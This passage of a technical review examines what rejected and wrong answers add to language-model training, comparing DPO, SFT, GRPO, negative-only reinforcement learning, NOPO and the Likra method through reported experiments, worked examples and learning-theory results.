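| "5" twice as often as "4", as in the reference model | 0.1 | 99.8% |
| "4" and "5" equally often | any | 33% |

The chosen answers are the same in all three rows, and the first two rows assume that the rejected answers come from the reference model. With β = 1, the optimal policy copies the chosen answers. With β = 0.1, it is almost always right even though half the chosen answers were wrong, because "4" is still more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. In the last row, the rejected answers look like the chosen ones, so the model learns nothing about which number is right.

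The paper argues that one can't reasonably expect DPO to produce answers much better than the chosen ones. Its formula supports this for β = 1, but the experiments used β = 0.1. In practice, training stops long before the optimum, so the calculation exaggerates what DPO would achieve. The two answers in a real pair also aren't independent when they are selected as the best and the worst.

According to another of the paper's theorems, training doesn't change the probability of an answer absent from the pairs. The theorem assumes that training adjusts each answer separately, but real models share parameters across answers. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, training on a pair that contained only "No" and "Never" raised the probability of "Yes".

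### The same chosen answers, with and without the rejected ones

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* does contain a comparison with SFT, although the paper uses it to make a different point. The researchers trained one model with SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers. They trained another with DPO, using the same chosen answers but taking each rejected answer from the current policy. Setting these beside the earlier DPO run with the worst answers as the rejected half gives a fairly direct test:

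| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| SFT on best answers | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, best over the policy's own answers | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

(MMLU tests general knowledge, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.)

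The rejected half added little on AlpacaEval 2, where SFT alone gained 23.1 points and DPO with the worst answers gained 23.8. It added more on three other benchmarks. The same DPO run gained about three points each on MMLU and IFEval, where SFT brought no improvement, and finished 5.1 points ahead of SFT on TruthfulQA.

With Open Assistant 2, a smaller set of 4,603 prompts, DPO with the worst answers also beat SFT on four of the five tests. The margins were mostly smaller, and SFT was 0.3 points ahead on GSM8K. The IFEval score fell from 74.3 to 71.5 with SFT and to 72.3 with DPO.

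The runs shared their prompts, chosen answers and batch size, but SFT used twice the peak learning rate and a slightly different optimiser setting. DPO also processes two answers for each prompt and measures its changes against a reference model. Any of these differences could explain part of SFT's weaker scores. However, the model in the third row of the table was also trained with the DPO loss and a reference model, and it scored much like the SFT model on everything except AlpacaEval 2. The two DPO runs differ mainly in their rejected answers, which suggests that the gains on MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA came from the worst answers rather than the loss.

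The paper's explanation for the similarity between the second and third rows is a neat piece of algebra. Early in training with a small β, DPO gives every pair nearly the same weight. If the rejected answers are samples from the policy, the average push on the policy from the rejected half is then

sum over all answers of p · ∇log p = sum of ∇p = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to one, so the pushes cancel. DPO is then approximately SFT on the chosen answers plus a weak pull towards the reference model. The pull's relative weight is β/2, or 0.05 at β = 0.1.

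The cancellation depends on rejecting the policy's answers regardless of their quality. In this experiment, training treated each of those answers as worse only because the policy wrote it, so the rejection carried no information about what was wrong with the answer. By contrast, a reward model had given each of the worst UltraFeedback answers a low score.

In a last experiment, the starting model wrote eight answers to some of the prompts, and this time the reward model scored them. The best one went into the pair. Changing 10% of the pairs this way raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 and GSM8K accuracy from 80.8% to 82.2%, though TruthfulQA fell by 1.9 points. When the existing chosen answers were poor, the gain on AlpacaEval 2 was only about 2 points. The paper describes the chosen answers as unchanged, but its published procedure replaces the chosen answer whenever the model's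 own answer scores higher. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from the rejected half.

### What each half does during a run

Benchmark scores can show that the rejected answers helped, but not when or how. Wang and colleagues developed a measure for this, which they call endpoint probing. They first train a model to the end and record the answers it gives to prompts outside the training set. These answers are the endpoints. Then they go back to saved copies of the model from earlier in the run, and calculate whether a small update from one half of the loss would make the endpoints more likely. The score for that half is

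∇L_end · ∇L_half

where L_end is the average of −log p over the endpoints. A positive score means that the half moves the model towards its eventual answers, and a negative score means that it moves the model away from them. Scores add up. If the chosen half scores +5 and the rejected half −3, the full loss scores +2. When the researchers made real single updates and measured the result, the scores predicted the changes almost perfectly.

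One study trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B with DPO on UltraFeedback. On other UltraFeedback prompts, the chosen half accounted for most of Pythia's movement towards its final answers, and the rejected half had no clear effect. On prompts from a different dataset of requests for help, the chosen half moved the models towards their final answers early in training, while the rejected half moved them away. These effects reversed later in training, between steps 120 and 150 for Qwen.

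Wang and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why DPO sometimes generalises better than SFT. That goes beyond what they measured, since an endpoint is only what the model ended up writing and may be a bad answer. A half that opposes the endpoints might do damage, or it might act as a regulariser that keeps the other half from going too far.

To find out which, the researchers removed each half during the phase in which it opposed the endpoints. They trained some models from the start on the chosen half alone, up to step 3,000 for Pythia and step 120 for Qwen. They also took DPO models from step 6,000 for Pythia and step 180 for Qwen and continued training them on the rejected half alone. GPT-5.5 compared all of these models with the models from before DPO. Removing either half lowered the win rate, so the opposing half was useful in each phase.

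This is one of the few direct tests of removing the rejected answers. The data were well matched, since the models used the same pairs and were compared at the same steps. However, the researchers didn't increase the weight of the remaining half to make up for the missing one. They also didn't correct the win rates for length, and a judge may favour longer answers.

The second part of the work complicates the ablations. In controlled DPO, or cDPO, the loss becomes

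2(1 − λ) · chosen half + 2λ · rejected half

and λ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the emphasis shifts from the chosen answers to the rejected ones. With λ = 0.5 it is ordinary DPO. For Qwen, the best schedule on validation data kept λ at 0 until step 100 and raised it steadily to 1 at step 200. The researchers report higher win rates than DPO on all three models tested, averaged over three runs. Even the schedules they didn't select did well, with win rates of 84% to 88% for Qwen (72% for DPO) and 70% to 78% for Llama3-8B (67% for DPO).

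For its first 100 steps, this schedule trains on the chosen half alone, as the ablation did. The factor of 2 should make little difference, because AdamW, the optimiser used here, largely cancels any constant multiplier on the loss. So leaving out the rejected answers early lowers the win rate at first, but a model can apparently recover and even finish ahead if they are added later. A developer who compared SFT and DPO after a short run could be wrong about a long one.

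At step 180, the ablation dropped the chosen half completely, while the cDPO schedule still gave it a weight of 0.4 and the rejected half 1.6. The schedule reduced the chosen half's weight to zero at step 200, but the researchers kept the checkpoint that scored best on validation data, which may come from before then. The results are consistent with the idea that the rejected half can dominate late in training, but they don't show that the chosen half can be dropped.

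### A different pattern in PPO and GRPO

With PPO and GRPO, the part of the loss that rewarded good outputs moved the models towards their final answers throughout, and the part that penalised bad ones moved them away. In PPO the two effects nearly cancelled. Wang and colleagues think the penalty keeps the policy exploring alternatives, which would be useful if some of them earned a higher reward. The scores are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because they don't measure whether the alternatives were any better.

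A single run suggests that the contrast with DPO depends more on the form of the loss than on whether the answers are sampled on-policy. In that run, a version of DPO sampled two new answers to each prompt before every update, and a reward model ranked them. The swap appeared again, at about the same stage as before.

The results for the controlled versions of PPO and GRPO are less convincing than those for cDPO. These versions mostly weaken the penalty at regular intervals, and they also beat the standard methods. The selected schedules at times removed 99% of the penalty for PPO on Llama3-8B, but never more than 1% for PPO on Qwen or 0.1% for GRPO on a function-calling task. Changes as small as the last two seem unlikely to cause a real improvement, so chance or the selection of the best schedule may have contributed.

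### Can rejected answers do the job alone?

Late in DPO training, continuing on the rejected half alone made the models worse, even though DPO's weight still shrank as the rejected answers lost probability. NPO is a more direct case because it trains only on rejected answers. Wang and colleagues tested it on forgetting invented authors and found that its updates pointed towards the model's final answers at every checkpoint, though this alignment weakened as training went on. Training on bad answers alone can therefore have a consistent direction, but that direction can still lead to poor answers.

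Methods that rely on rejected answers usually add an anchor, something that holds the rest of the distribution in place. One option is a penalty for losing probability on answers that the reference model often gives:

log p(rejected) + β · sum over all answers of p_ref · log(p_ref / p)

The preference method PMPO, which can train on good or bad answers alone, has an anchor of this kind. Suppose the reference model gives "5" a probability of 0.60, "4" 0.30, "6" 0.09 and "3" 0.01, and every rejected answer is "5". With β = 2, the loss is lowest when "5" has fallen to 0.20 and the others have doubled, "4" to 0.60, "6" to 0.18 and "3" to 0.02. The unpenalised answers keep their proportions relative to one another, unlike in the squeezing effect.

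The anchor has to be strong enough, though. If β is below 1/0.60, or about 1.7, the loss has no minimum and training keeps lowering the probability of "5", as the plain penalty does. Penalising mistakes that the model almost never makes requires a much stronger anchor than penalising its common ones. If every rejected answer were "3", for example, β would have to exceed 100.

The model's own answers can also take the place of human-approved ones. Distributional dispreference optimisation (D2O) contrasts them with answers that humans have labelled as bad. The formula from *What Matters in Data for DPO?* suggests why this can work. Suppose the chosen answers are ordinary samples from the reference model, which writes "5" twice as often as "4", while 90% of the rejected answers are "5" and 10% are "4". With β = 1, the optimal policy makes "4" 2.25 times as likely as "5", although nobody marked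 "4" as correct. If the rejected answers also contained "5" only twice as often as "4", the odds would not change, so the bad answers have to be worse than what the model usually writes.

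## In reinforcement learning with checked answers, what do the failures add?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't need pairs, so researchers can train a model on only its right answers or only its wrong ones and compare the results. The model writes these answers during training, so the comparison shows what it learns from its own current mistakes.

### How GRPO scores a failure

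Zhu and colleagues give the formula for GRPO's relative score as

score = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where r is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. For a group of four answers, the scores are:

| Right answers in the group | Score of each right answer | Score of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 |
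| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | |

The scores GRPO gives to a group of answers always add up to zero. On a hard problem, a lone right answer gets a large reward and each failure a small penalty. On an easy problem, a lone failure gets a large penalty (−3.87 in a group of 16) and each right answer a small reward. GRPO therefore penalises a mistake most heavily on problems the model nearly always solves, and not at all on problems it never solves.

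Zhu and colleagues dropped this scaling so they could train on right and wrong answers separately. Their positive-only training uses only the right answers, each with a reward of +1, and their negative-only training uses only the wrong ones, each with a reward of −1. Within each setup all the rewards are the same, so subtracting the mean would reduce them to zero and leave the model nothing to learn from.

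### Right answers only, or wrong answers only

Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra pretraining on mathematics, and 7,500 training problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. In each round of training, the model wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 problems. Afterwards, the researchers had the model write 256 answers to each test problem and calculated Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct.

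Pass@k with a large k can reveal differences between models that have the same ordinary accuracy. Suppose one model always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have a Pass@1 of 50%. With eight tries at each problem, the first model still solves 50% and the second solves 99.6%.

The results on the MATH test problems were as follows, in per cent:

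| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 83.7 | 91.6 | 96.9 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 86.7 | 91.7 | 96.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 85.6 | 90.6 | 95.5 |

PPO raised single-try accuracy by 13.4 points, and penalising wrong answers without rewarding right ones raised it by 12.5. The model trained only on right answers gained 10.9 points but did worse than the untrained model when given four or more tries. With 256 tries, it failed on 8.8% of the problems, compared with 3.1% for the untrained model.

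On two smaller tests, positive-only training had the best single-try accuracy of all the methods. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, it scored 11.6% and negative-only training scored 10.0%. With 256 tries, negative-only training did better, at 53.3% against 43.3%, but that is 16 problems against 13. The evidence from MATH is much stronger.

Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, which can either reason at length before answering (thinking mode) or answer directly. They trained and tested it in direct mode. Negative-only training raised its Pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the untrained model's 94.5% in thinking mode, and GRPO reached 93.9%. Positive-only training improved nothing and lowered some scores. The model could therefore already solve these problems, and the penalties helped bring out that ability in direct mode. Zhu and colleagues conclude something similar from their gradient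 analysis, in which the penalty moves probability towards alternatives that are already plausible under the model and doesn't teach it new behaviour.

The comparison with PPO and GRPO is slightly uneven, because those two runs included a small penalty for drifting from the reference model and the others didn't. That doesn't affect the contrast between right answers and wrong ones.

### Why rewarding successes narrows the answers

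Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is the sum of −p · log p over all of them. For the four probabilities in the earlier example (0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01), the entropy is 0.93, the same as for 2.5 equally likely tokens. If training raised the top token to 0.97 and left 0.01 for each of the others, the entropy would drop to 0.17, the same as for 1.2 equally likely tokens.

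Zhu and colleagues found that entropy on the test problems dropped quickly in positive-only training, stayed close to its starting level in negative-only training, and fell more gradually with PPO and GRPO. The positive-only model was also more likely than the others to get all eight of its answers to a training problem right. When that happens, negative-only training has no wrong answers to penalize, but positive-only training keeps reinforcing the same solutions.

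Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, give two mathematical reasons why rewards favour solutions that are already common. First, a model is rewarded only for the right answers it happens to write. In eight samples, a solution with probability 0.20 appears at least once 83% of the time, and one with probability 0.01 only 8% of the time. Second, when training rewards several right answers, the most probable one gains the most probability. If training raises the combined probability of Alice's two right answers from 0.30 to 0.70 and multiplies both by the same factor, the one that started at 0.20 gains 0.27 and the one that started at 0.10 gains 0.13.

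The effect reverses among wrong answers, where the most likely mistakes lose the most probability. The theory describes the best policy under a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Zhu and colleagues left that penalty out of their positive-only and negative-only runs, so the theory explains the direction of their results but not the size.

High entropy isn't useful in itself. Gai and colleagues tested a bonus that encouraged variety in all answers, right and wrong. It helped on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with many valid solutions, but hurt on a set of maths problems that have few. Their method encourages variety only among right answers, and they report better results whether the model gets one try or several. The large drop in Pass@256 after positive-only training is therefore more informative than the drop in entropy, because it reflects right answers that the model no longer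 finds.

Zhu and colleagues combined training on right and wrong answers in a method they call Weighted-REINFORCE, which gives each right answer a reward of +0.1 and each wrong answer −1. On MATH, it matched PPO's Pass@1 of 76.6% and reached 96.7% at 256 tries. It also avoided the noticeable decline in performance that negative-only training showed over hundreds of updates.

### Where training on failures alone breaks down

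Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the separation on three models and got less encouraging results. They compared each half with DAPO, an extension of GRPO that skips prompts whose answers are all correct or all incorrect.

| Starting model | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | improved, less than with both | improved, less than with both |
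| Qwen3-8B-Base | learned to guess without working | no steady progress, garbled text |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | got worse | got worse |

When Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on right answers only, its solutions became shorter and shorter until it wrote just a final answer with no steps. When it was trained on wrong answers only, each update moved probability from likely tokens to others. Over time, irrelevant tokens became more common and the output turned into nonsense. This spreading of probability is roughly the opposite of the squeezing effect, in which penalties on unlikely tokens concentrate probability on the most likely one.

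DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had already learned long solutions from a stronger model. Training it only on failures lowered its performance more than training it only on successes did on the training problems, but less on the validation problems. Tang and colleagues conclude that failures help a model generalise, though here performance on the validation problems still fell.

They also counted short word sequences in the models' answers. Negative-only training produced the most sequences that had never appeared before, which they interpret as the discovery of new reasoning. But garbled text also contains new sequences, so this measure can't distinguish new reasoning from nonsense.

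The two teams' results largely agree on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the only model both trained. Training on either the correct or the incorrect answers alone improved it, and negative-only training matched DAPO's Pass@32. Their results differ on other models, possibly because penalties work only if the starting model already has good alternatives to shift probability to. Extra pretraining on mathematics would provide these, and a plain base model might lack them. However, the DeepSeek model got worse despite being the strongest of Tang and colleagues' three at the start, so a capable starting model is not enough.

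Training length is a more likely cause. Tang and colleagues trained for 300 steps and, by their published settings, divided each step's batch of answers into 16 updates, for about 4,800 in total. Zhu and colleagues had already seen performance decline after hundreds of updates of negative-only training, and they made only four updates per batch. By the last of 16 updates, a model is learning from answers that a noticeably older version of itself wrote, so more of the penalties may fall on answers it would no longer give.

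The choice of metric also accounts for some of the difference. Zhu and colleagues' case for negative-only training rests mostly on Pass@k with a large k, where keeping the original variety of answers is enough to give it an advantage over PPO and GRPO. A developer who needs one good answer per question would get slightly worse results from negative-only training. The two teams also used different training problems. Because all of these conditions changed together, the experiments can't show which one caused the collapse.

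Both teams found that a modest weight on right answers works better than none. Tang and colleagues multiplied the rewards or the penalties by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and only the ratio between them mattered much. Weighting right answers half as heavily as wrong ones gave the best validation results. They didn't test a ratio of 0.1 in that experiment, but they included Weighted-REINFORCE in their final comparison. Its average score was 0.8 to 1.2 points higher than DAPO's on all three models, including the two on which negative-only training had failed. Those margins are not much larger than the reported uncertainty of about 0.5 to 0.8 points.

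Their own method, A3PO, gives extra weight to the least probable fifth of tokens in right answers and the most probable fifth in wrong ones. The weight starts at double and returns to normal by step 200. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the average over three maths tests rose from 48.3% to 53.2%. Applying the extra weight only to right answers or only to wrong ones gave 50.8% in each case, so on this evidence the heavier penalties helped about as much as the heavier rewards. The researchers tested the models every five steps and reported the best checkpoint on the same benchmarks, which inflates every method's score and hides any later collapse.

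They reduce the extra weight over time because penalties worsen a mismatch between two programs. Developers usually generate answers with one program and calculate updates with the other, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Tang and colleagues found that training on wrong answers widens this difference, and that heavier penalties widen it further.

### How far successes alone can go

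Results so far suggest that training on failures mainly preserves variety in the model's answers and matters much less for single-try accuracy. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) provides a strong test of the claim about accuracy. Its baseline, RAFT, repeats rejection-sampling fine-tuning throughout training, with four new answers to each of 1,024 problems at every iteration.

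A second version, RAFT++, borrows two features from PPO. It adjusts for the fact that the model changes while it learns from a batch, and it uses clipping to limit how far each batch can raise a token's probability. This puts the positive-only method on the same footing as GRPO, which has both features. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of maths problems:

| Method | Trains on failures? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
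|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | no | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE (+1 or −1) | yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ scored 0.2 points lower than GRPO on one model and 0.8 points lower on the other. It scored 2.2 and 3.4 points higher than REINFORCE, the simplest method that penalises failures. Adding the correction and clipping to RAFT raised its score by 3.8 points on the Qwen model, far more than the gap between RAFT++ and GRPO. A researcher who compared GRPO with plain RAFT could easily credit the failures with an improvement that came from clipping.

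Xiong and colleagues measured accuracy in a way that favors positive-only training. They sampled answers at a temperature of 1, which draws tokens at the probabilities the model gives them. Zhu and colleagues used 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 1, the untrained Qwen model solved only 41.3% of a 500-problem selection from MATH, compared with the 63.2% that Zhu and colleagues measured on MATH (the prompts also differed). Any training that concentrates the distribution will therefore raise accuracy a lot. Xiong and colleagues also didn't measure Pass@k with many tries, where positive-only training had lost the most in the other experiment.

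They did find an early sign of the same problem. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed around iteration 100, once its entropy had dropped low, and GRPO overtook it. This fits Wang and colleagues' suggestion that GRPO's penalties keep a model exploring.

A developer can preserve some of that exploration without training on failures. RAFT++ normally stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by 20% since the batch began. When Xiong and colleagues raised this limit to 28% on the Llama model, entropy became more stable and the later stages of training went better. A small change in how training treats successes may therefore replace part of what failures contribute.

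### Problems on which every answer fails

REINFORCE trains on failures and did worse than RAFT++, so some penalties must do harm. To find out which, Xiong and colleagues removed different groups of prompts from REINFORCE on the Llama model. Training reward improved most when they removed prompts whose answers were all wrong, while removing those whose answers were all right made little difference.

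GRPO already ignores prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that this filtering explains most of its advantage over REINFORCE. Their version of REINFORCE that also drops these prompts averaged 56.4% and 28.5% on the two models, level with GRPO.

One of their results doesn't fit this explanation. Another version subtracted the mean reward of each group, which also reduces the scores of an all-wrong group to zero, but its training reward didn't improve. The filtered version differs in that it keeps scores of +1 and −1 for the remaining answers. So filtering out problems with only wrong answers clearly helped REINFORCE, but it may not be the whole reason GRPO works better.

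### When a penalty holds back the right answer

Even on a problem that the model sometimes solves, a penalty can slow its learning. This is the lazy likelihood displacement mentioned earlier, in which right answers gain little probability or lose some. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) gives the condition as

log p after training < log p before training + ε

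for some small ε. With ε = 0.1, Alice's right answer would have to rise from 0.20 to at least 0.22 to escape the label. The effect was frequent in experiments with GRPO and its variants.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) studies models that answer questions with a search tool. In this kind of training, the search results stay in the model's context but don't count as part of its answer. According to a theorem in the paper, right actions gain less probability, or lose some, when the wrong answers are unlikely under the current model and when the model represents the right and wrong answers similarly. Work on the squeezing effect and the CHES score had already identified these two conditions in DPO.

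Similar answers are common when a model uses search. The model might send the same sensible query in two attempts and get the same page, but misread it in only one. Penalizing the whole failed attempt also penalizes the query, which was fine.

GRPO's scaling may add to the problem by strengthening the penalties on rare failures, which on-policy sampling would otherwise keep small on average. If one answer in 16 fails, a score of −1 for that failure averages −0.06 per sample, while GRPO's score of −3.87 averages −0.24. GRPO penalises failures on easy problems most because they are rare by definition, though they don't necessarily consist of unlikely tokens.

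### Checks that can only prove an answer wrong

All of these experiments assume that the checker is right. Xu and colleagues' NOPO method is meant for checks that can prove an answer wrong but not right, so it penalises failures and never rewards a pass.

To find out how unreliable a pass can be, they compared cheap checks with complete ones on five sets of problems. For the three programming sets, the cheap check was the handful of tests published with each problem (about two on CodeContests, where the full set has 12). For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, it only confirmed that the answer had the right format and used permitted values. For the maths problems of OlympiadBench, the same model reread its solution and looked for a definite error. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, with pass@16 measured by the complete checks:

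| Problems | Passing answers that were wrong | Wrong answers that the check caught | Untrained | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 64.5% | 87.9% | 13.62 | 15.89 | 19.52 |
| CodeContests | 20.7% | 91.3% | 41.18 | 43.75 | 50.47 |
| LiveCodeBench | 24.0% | 89.2% | 34.44 | 36.17 | 39.61 |
| ZebraLogic | 73.0% | 34.8% | 71.25 | 74.38 | 79.37 |
| OlympiadBench | 46.3% | 12.5% | 73.78 | 74.44 | 75.33 |
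| Average | | | 46.85 | 48.93 | 52.86 |

On TACO, the tests caught 88% of wrong programs, yet almost two thirds of the programs that passed were wrong, because the model rarely solves these problems. The two percentages imply that only about 6 programs in 100 were correct. Of the other 94, about 11 passed the tests. Wrong programs therefore made up nearly twice as many of the passes as correct ones, so training that rewards a pass would mostly reward mistakes.

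Failures were much more reliable. A failed test or a broken format rule always meant a wrong answer, and about 96% of the answers the model rejected on OlympiadBench were wrong.

NOPO scales its penalties by the share of the group that passed, so the total penalty for a prompt is proportional to p · (1 − p), where p is the share that failed. A prompt with 80% failures therefore gets the same total penalty as one with 20%, whereas NPO alone would penalize the first four times as much as the second. A prompt whose answers all fail gets no penalty, which is consistent with what Xiong and colleagues found.

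With the larger Qwen3-8B, the averages were 44.94 before training, 48.27 with GRPO and 52.13 with NOPO. GRPO scored higher than NOPO only on OlympiadBench, by 76.97 to 76.52. In that case the model had caught only 8.8% of its own wrong answers before training, so NOPO had few failures to learn from.

Xu and colleagues argue that rewarding false passes hurts GRPO. In support of this, the share of false passes rose during training on CodeContests with GRPO, but fell from 20.7% to 16.6% with NOPO. False passes do not seem to be GRPO's main problem, though, because NOPO's lead would then be largest where they are most common. Its largest lead, 6.7 points, was on CodeContests with Qwen3-4B, where false passes were nearly the least common. NOPO's lead depended more on how many wrong answers the check caught.

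NOPO's advantage probably has more to do with variety, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The results for Qwen3-4B on CodeContests show the same reversal between few and many tries:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 | Pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.04 | 33.51 | 41.18 | 51.05 |
| GRPO | 37.23 | 40.74 | 43.75 | 48.54 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.39 | 37.01 | 47.63 | 63.60 |
| NOPO | 26.87 | 40.58 | 50.47 | 66.95 |

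With a single try, GRPO was more than ten points ahead of NOPO, even though it had been rewarding some false passes. On LiveCodeBench, NOPO's single-try accuracy was slightly below the untrained model's. But with 512 tries at each CodeContests problem, NOPO solved 160 of the 239 problems, compared with 122 for the untrained model. It solved 40 problems that the untrained model hadn't and lost only 2. This is a stronger result than the one on MATH, where negative-only training just kept the variety the model already had.

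In the main experiments, Xu and colleagues tested the models on the same problems used in training, although training never used the complete checks. The transfer results are better evidence because they come from different problems. Qwen3-4B averaged 23.66 on three other sets of programming problems without this training, 23.30 after training on CodeContests with GRPO, and 29.49 after training on CodeContests with NOPO.

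In an ablation, Qwen3-4B trained on TACO averaged 38.67 on three other sets with the simple −1 penalty and 38.53 with NPO's fading penalty. Adding the group weight raised the average to 41.44. The untrained model averaged 32.84, so even the simplest form of negative-only training transferred well. NPO's fading penalty had prevented collapse in unlearning, where training keeps returning to the same texts, but it made no visible difference when the model wrote new failures at every step.

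It didn't make long training safe either. Xu and colleagues ran at most 150 steps and warn that entropy can grow out of control in any method that relies mainly on penalties. When that happened, they used the last checkpoint saved beforehand, so their results show what negative-only training can achieve if someone stops it in time.

A high pass@k also helps only a user who can recognise the right answer among k candidates, and NOPO is meant for tasks without a complete check. On CodeContests, the published tests identify correct programs fairly well, since about five in six of the NOPO model's programs that passed them were correct. On TACO, most of the untrained model's passing programs were wrong, so a user could have a correct program among 16 candidates but be unable to tell which one it is.

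## Which failures teach the most, and why?

A check that catches more wrong answers gives a model more failures to learn from, but the model can learn much more from some failures than from others. A failure is most informative when it rules out a mistaken idea that is consistent with all the successes.

### What a counterexample can rule out

Suppose a learner has to work out which whole numbers a checker accepts, and has seen it accept 4, 8 and 12. "Accept every even number" and "accept every multiple of 4" both fit. If the true rule is multiples of 4, both will fit every later success too, because every multiple of 4 is even. A single failure can separate them. Seeing the checker reject 6 rules out the even-number rule, but seeing it reject 7 teaches the learner nothing new, because both rules already exclude 7.

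The rejected 6 is a near-miss, a wrong answer that closely resembles a right one. Hamdan and Yuret trace the idea to Patrick Winston's 1970 MIT doctoral thesis, which emphasised the value of near-misses for learning concepts.

The learner could find the rule without the rejected 6 by always guessing the narrowest rule that fits. If every possible rule has the form "accept the multiples of n", the learner can guess that n is the greatest common divisor of the numbers accepted so far. Once n itself has appeared, the guess is right and never changes.

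This caution doesn't always work. Suppose the checker accepts either all numbers or only those up to some limit, and the learner has seen it accept 1 to 10. If there is no limit, a learner that keeps guessing the lowest possible one will never discover that. If the learner decides there is no limit when the limit is actually 10, no later success will correct it. But if the checker rejects 11, the learner knows that the limit is 10.

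E. Mark Gold proved a general version of this in 1967. He treated a language as a set of permitted strings and asked whether a learner's guesses would eventually become correct and stay correct. For some families of languages, no learner can do this from examples alone, although labelled examples and counterexamples are enough.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, apply the idea to false statements by language models. Their detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce a given statement. It must eventually settle on the right answer about whether the model produces any falsehoods. They prove that this is possible only when true examples alone are enough to identify the whole set of truths, which is rare. If the detector also receives false statements labelled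 as false, it can always succeed by checking whether the model would produce any of them.

(They give the multiples of n as a case where detection from true examples is impossible. This is a slip, since the greatest common divisor identifies those sets. The family with a possible upper limit is a valid example.)

However, judging a model is harder in this theory than producing good answers. Karbasi and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who showed that a program can learn to generate new valid strings from examples alone. It does this by staying well inside the set of valid strings, without having to find the set's boundary.

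These theorems describe what some algorithm could learn with unlimited time and data. They don't cover how many failures it would need or what gradient training does with them. The detector's guarantee also assumes that every false statement eventually appears with the right label. Many training problems are also easier than the ones in these theorems. For example, a learner that knows Alice's problem has only one answer can infer from the correct answer "4" that "5" is wrong.

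Prior knowledge can also replace counterexamples. Johnson (2004) describes a similar argument that if nobody tells children which sentences are wrong, something else must stop them from learning too permissive a grammar. Johnson adds that people disagree about what Gold's theorem shows. Pretraining also gives a language model strong priors, so experiments are needed to measure how much training on failures adds.

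### Putting the wrong answers in a separate model

Hamdan and Yuret isolated the value of wrong answers by training two copies of a model. One learned from questions with right answers and the other from questions with wrong answers. Both used ordinary SFT, so no loss penalised anything. To choose between the options in a multiple-choice test, the combined system, Likra, scores each one by

log p(answer) under the first model − log p(answer) under the second

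One of the test's questions asks which substance is a compound. The right answer is "table salt", and "salt water" is a tempting wrong one. Suppose the first model gives table salt a probability of 0.010 and salt water 0.012, while the second gives them 0.005 and 0.020 (invented numbers). The first model alone would choose salt water. Likra chooses table salt because it is twice as likely under the first model as under the second, while salt water is only 0.6 times as likely.

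The table shows accuracy on the school science test in per cent:

| Model | Before training | SFT on right answers | Likra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.7 | 64.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |

Most of the improvement came suddenly. Increasing the number of wrong examples from 64 to 128, which took only eight more updates, raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of right examples typically added less than one point. Hamdan and Yuret's claim that a wrong example can be worth ten right ones refers to this short stretch of training. The right examples were also largely unnecessary, since the learning curve looked much the same when the original pretrained model replaced the first copy.

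The researchers trained the second model on three sets of wrong answers to find out which helped most. The wrong options from the same question worked best, followed by wrong answers to other science questions. Completely unrelated text, such as "is playing the piano", was the least useful, but it still raised accuracy to about 70%, more than SFT on right answers did.

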